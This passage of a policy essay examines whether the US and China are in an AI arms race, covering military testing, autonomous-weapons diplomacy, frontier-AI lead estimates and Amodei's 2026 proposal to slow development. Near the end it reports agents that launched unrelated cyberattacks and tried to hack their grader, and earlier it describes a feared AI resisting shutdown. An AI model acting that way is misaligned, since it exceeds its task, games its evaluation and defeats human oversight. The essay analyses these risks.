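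None of these figures shows that AI made targeting less accurate. Showing that would require error rates for targets chosen with and without the software, and strike counts don't provide them. The closest thing to testimony about Scharre's mechanism comes from a former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgment. The official suggested that "the pace and the urgency" of deployment might explain this, but was guessing and did not mention a rival.

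Orders to hurry do not always speed up the work, either. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for showing initial results from the memorandum's main projects. They also criticise a presidential memorandum of 5 June. It made the reliability and control of AI one of its four aims and repeated the 30-day target for new models, but it did not assign the safety work to a particular office or fund it.

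A race to the bottom also requires a rival that cuts corners, and there is little evidence of one. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably test military AI less rigorously than the United States, but this was a forecast by a competitor. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) says that the Chinese military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, but this interest isn't evidence of carelessness. Chinese strategists evidently know that such systems are fragile, since their army is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language articles, also found defence experts who thought technical problems could hinder their own military's use of AI, but their concerns don't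 show how carefully Chinese units test the systems they field.

### What became of Scharre's remedies

Scharre wanted states to improve their own TEVV first and then encourage others to do the same. Any government can claim to care about safety, so he recommended costly signals that an insincere government would be less willing to send, such as paying for test facilities. He also proposed confidence-building measures, such as codes of conduct, and asked officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race".

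Reassurance would not, however, change A's choice in the first version of the invented example, because A gains by cutting tests even when it is certain that B will test. Signals help governments that would prefer to test as long as their rivals do too. For other governments, better TEVV matters more because it reveals the harm from accidents that they are overlooking.

For a time Washington followed much of the advice. In January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the update as a sign of transparency. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the directive sets testing requirements and says that humans must be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A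 month later the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI that included a commitment to rigorous testing. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

The directive survived the change of administration in 2025, although Steckler notes that the Pentagon had to update it by September 2026. Much of the rest has been reversed. If funding tests is a costly signal of care, publicly cutting the testing office signals the opposite to rivals. Hegseth's memorandum used the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace.

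In November 2024, in an early result of American talks with China, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the risk of AI launching nuclear weapons by mistake, but it does not commit either military to testing the rest of its AI.

Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has moved slowly too. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They did agree to open a path towards some kind of international agreement, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states wanted binding rules. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop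 Killer Robots counted 98 in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. Even a binding treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to a human.

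## The dispute over the race framing since 2021

While the diplomats in Geneva were discussing weapons, most of the public argument about an AI race concerned frontier AI. In 2021 Scharre wrote about systems that armed forces buy, test and deploy. The prize is now a general model that a private company builds, mostly for civilian customers. Some people expect such models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable humans, and then to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. If the first country to get there could dominate all the others, coming second would be a disaster however little either side had spent on its armed forces.

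Scharre's spending test cannot show whether this is true. Wallace's definition counts military budgets, but private companies supply most of the money at the frontier. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put that year's planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. That is about eleven times what the Pentagon requested for AI and joint command systems for fiscal 2027. Adding company money to the military budgets would not fix the test, because the companies spend partly to beat one another. Growth in spending also does not show what the leader would win, which is what the frontier debate is about.

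Direct replies to Scharre are hard to find. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists Scharre's article in a footnote among works that challenge the arms-race narrative, then sets that question aside. Most people who call the contest a race argue against Scharre's thesis without mentioning it. Scharre never ruled out a future race, and in 2023 he warned that poor coordination could bring about a dangerous one.

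### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an ambitious version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that a state with the resulting superintelligence could develop weapons that made its rivals' forces obsolete. He thought a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

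Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety. He argued that a government two months ahead of its rival could not risk stopping to fix a faulty system, but a government two years ahead could. Scharre worries that competition makes states cut their testing, while Aschenbrenner hoped that a large lead would give one of them time to test. Both could be right, since a large lead makes delay less risky, but a state has to race to get one, and its rival may speed up in response.

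The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). This claim does not depend on superintelligence and is closer to Scharre's view that the biggest national advantages will come through the economy. But the industrial revolution, his own example, had no single winner, since Britain and Germany both grew rich.

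Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but accepts much of the case for racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?* Amodei expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are avoiding. He adds that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had argued in May that democracies must lead and could do so because they have far more computing power.

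### What a lead is worth

These arguments are strongest if a lead is large, lasts, and gives its holder real power. Recent estimates of the American lead run from two to nine months. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", put it at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). One article in The Cipher Brief reported a gap of three to six months for Chinese open-source models, or closer to seven by the estimates of the research group Epoch AI, and another put the gap at two to three months. Abiri reports that the performance gap shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, although test scores also bunch together as the best models approach full marks.

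The value of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that one country is L months ahead. It is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead would give these ratios:

- Doubling every 12 months: 2^0.5, or about 1.4 times
- Doubling every 3 months: 2^2, or 4 times
- Doubling every month: 2^6, or 64 times

No single number really measures capability. Still, the calculation shows why people who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, worry about gaps that would hardly matter in another industry. Amodei believes recursive self-improvement has begun and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

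The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, because competitors learn what the leader knows. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models, using more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

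Copying does not usually put the copier ahead. A guest on a Stanford podcast, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, said that distillation leaves a company behind the frontier, though the capabilities it gains may still be dangerous once the models are good enough. Some technological leads have also lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, whereas AI spreads through papers and staff who change jobs. This contrast holds only partly, because training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips.

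Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for them. They expect diminishing returns, and say that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The second claim depends on the first, because a rival would catch up only if the leader's progress slowed. If both countries' systems doubled in capability every three months, a rival six months behind would remain a quarter as capable indefinitely.

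Turning a lead into military power looks harder. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to armed forces, which need years to absorb AI. Bauschard notes that the drones in Amodei's example would also require minerals, factories, engineers and organised units. Scharre has made a similar point about AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2026 chapter of his for the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a government could use a new attack soon after its model found one, so the danger of a short lead is clearer there than with drones.

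### Is "race" the wrong word?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. They say military capabilities will keep accumulating, and a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They agree with Scharre that racing erodes safety and that each side's investment alarms the other, but they disagree with him about the stakes. They consider a lead in AI much like a lead in any other globally competitive industry, while Scharre compares AI to the technologies that let Europe dominate the world.

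Arbel and Tokson's argument works better against the Action Plan than against Aschenbrenner. Superintelligence would be a finish line if its owner could use it to stop everyone else from building their own. Arbel and Tokson accept that its advantages could be enormous, but answer that nobody knows how to control it, so building it first would be like running into a brick wall. That is a good reason not to build superintelligence, but it does not rule out a finish line.

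Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think a slower United States would let China win are misreading China's capabilities. The "missile gap" was the American belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. The comparison fits Scharre's security dilemma well, since a state can respond to a threat it has only imagined.

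China's intentions may be as easy to misread as its capabilities. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that Americans would be wrong to assume China shares their fixation on the most advanced models. China had not bought any of the chips that Washington's loosened export controls now allowed it to buy. Its leaders apparently preferred to build up domestic suppliers, even if that meant shortages. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because of the constraints they face.

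Vagle's argument is in tension with Arbel and Tokson's, though both count against racing. One depends on China being far enough behind that the United States has time to slow down. The other depends on knowledge leaking within months, which would keep China close behind and make a lead worth little.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri focuses more on what people use the idea of a race to justify than on whether a race exists. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, for example, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. A year later, Sacks similarly argued that overregulation could cause America to lose its lead.

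Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and moving faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. His case against the second is the weakest. He argues that good rules often help companies innovate, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A rule that made a company test a new model for three months would still delay its release, even if the delay might be worthwhile.

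Abiri is close to Scharre on the third assumption, because both think a state can endanger itself by hurrying. Abiri fears that unregulated models would help foreign propagandists and make biological weapons accessible to more people. But Scharre wanted militaries to test their own systems better, while Abiri defends laws that bind private companies. A government could therefore follow all of Scharre's advice about weapons and still leave those companies almost unregulated.

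Abiri also attributes the belief's popularity to companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. He may be right about their motives, but people who benefit from a claim can still be correct. His argument about how deregulation affects security is more useful because it would hold even if the race were real.

### A race that could end in loss of control

Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a race to superintelligence seriously, and for that reason they oppose racing. They see three dangers: the United States might lose, the competition might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI.

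War could come if a state falling behind struck before its rival's advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power to stop its research would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and much of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, already a possible cause of war. Because AI is hard to count, as Scharre also noted, each side might overestimate its chances.

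The third danger Rendall and colleagues fear is a system with goals that its makers never intended, which would resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving them. This goes well beyond Scharre's fear of weapons too fast for people to direct. The state that won such a race could lose everything along with its rival. In the earlier two-state example, the harm from cutting tests would then be so great that a state would no longer gain by cutting them.

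A government might accept all this and still race if it thought its rival would build the system anyway, and less carefully. Amodei has a similar fear about China. China's actual plans are therefore crucial, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

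### Can talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson suspect that American leaders may be bringing about the race they describe. Announcing a race and investing heavily could set off a security dilemma, and Washington would then take Beijing's response as proof that it was right about the race. Scharre had a similar worry when he asked officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race".

There is decent evidence that the idea of a contest with China influenced American policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and then a policy of speeding up American companies and slowing Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses Wired's reporting to trace the October 2022 chip export controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown research centre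 and the White House science office. The controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, so the boom that followed cannot explain them.

It is much harder to show that American talk changed what China did. Good evidence would be a shift in Chinese investment soon after American statements, and internal documents in which Chinese officials cited those statements as their reason. Even then, the effect of the statements would be hard to separate from the effect of American actions. Export controls would have alarmed Beijing even if no American had used the word "race", and ChatGPT would have attracted Chinese investors anyway. The best comparison would be a period in which American rhetoric changed but policy did not.

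So far the strong version of the claim looks doubtful. Americans have talked about an AI race with China for years, yet neither Lohn nor Rendall and colleagues think China has made superintelligence its overriding aim. China's preference for its own chips does look like a reaction to the United States, but more plausibly to its export controls than to speeches.

### The proposal to slow down

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, was a practical test of these arguments. He was worried about recursive self-improvement and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace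 of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened, and accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. But a company that slows alone may lose its place to a competitor. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to act alone only on the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially as Anthropic was winning.

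President Trump refused to slow down, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) stated the objection in its headline.

Amodei had tried to answer that objection in advance. According to Bauschard, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. This limit is a difficulty for his own plan, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Even the highest estimate above puts the United States only nine months ahead, so democracies acting alone would use up their lead before gaining a year.

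He might find more time in two ways. The first depends on how much Chinese developers copy American work. If they rely heavily on copying, slowing the American frontier would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. How much less is unclear, since they also do original work. The second way is an agreement with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal.

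Some cooperation continued despite the talk of winning. By early October Bessent was criticising AI "alarmism" but also saying that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

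That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the government's steps and proposed laws including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiated. If Salib is right about China, those two conditions will make an agreement on pace much harder to reach, because Chinese leaders could take them as a request to stay behind.
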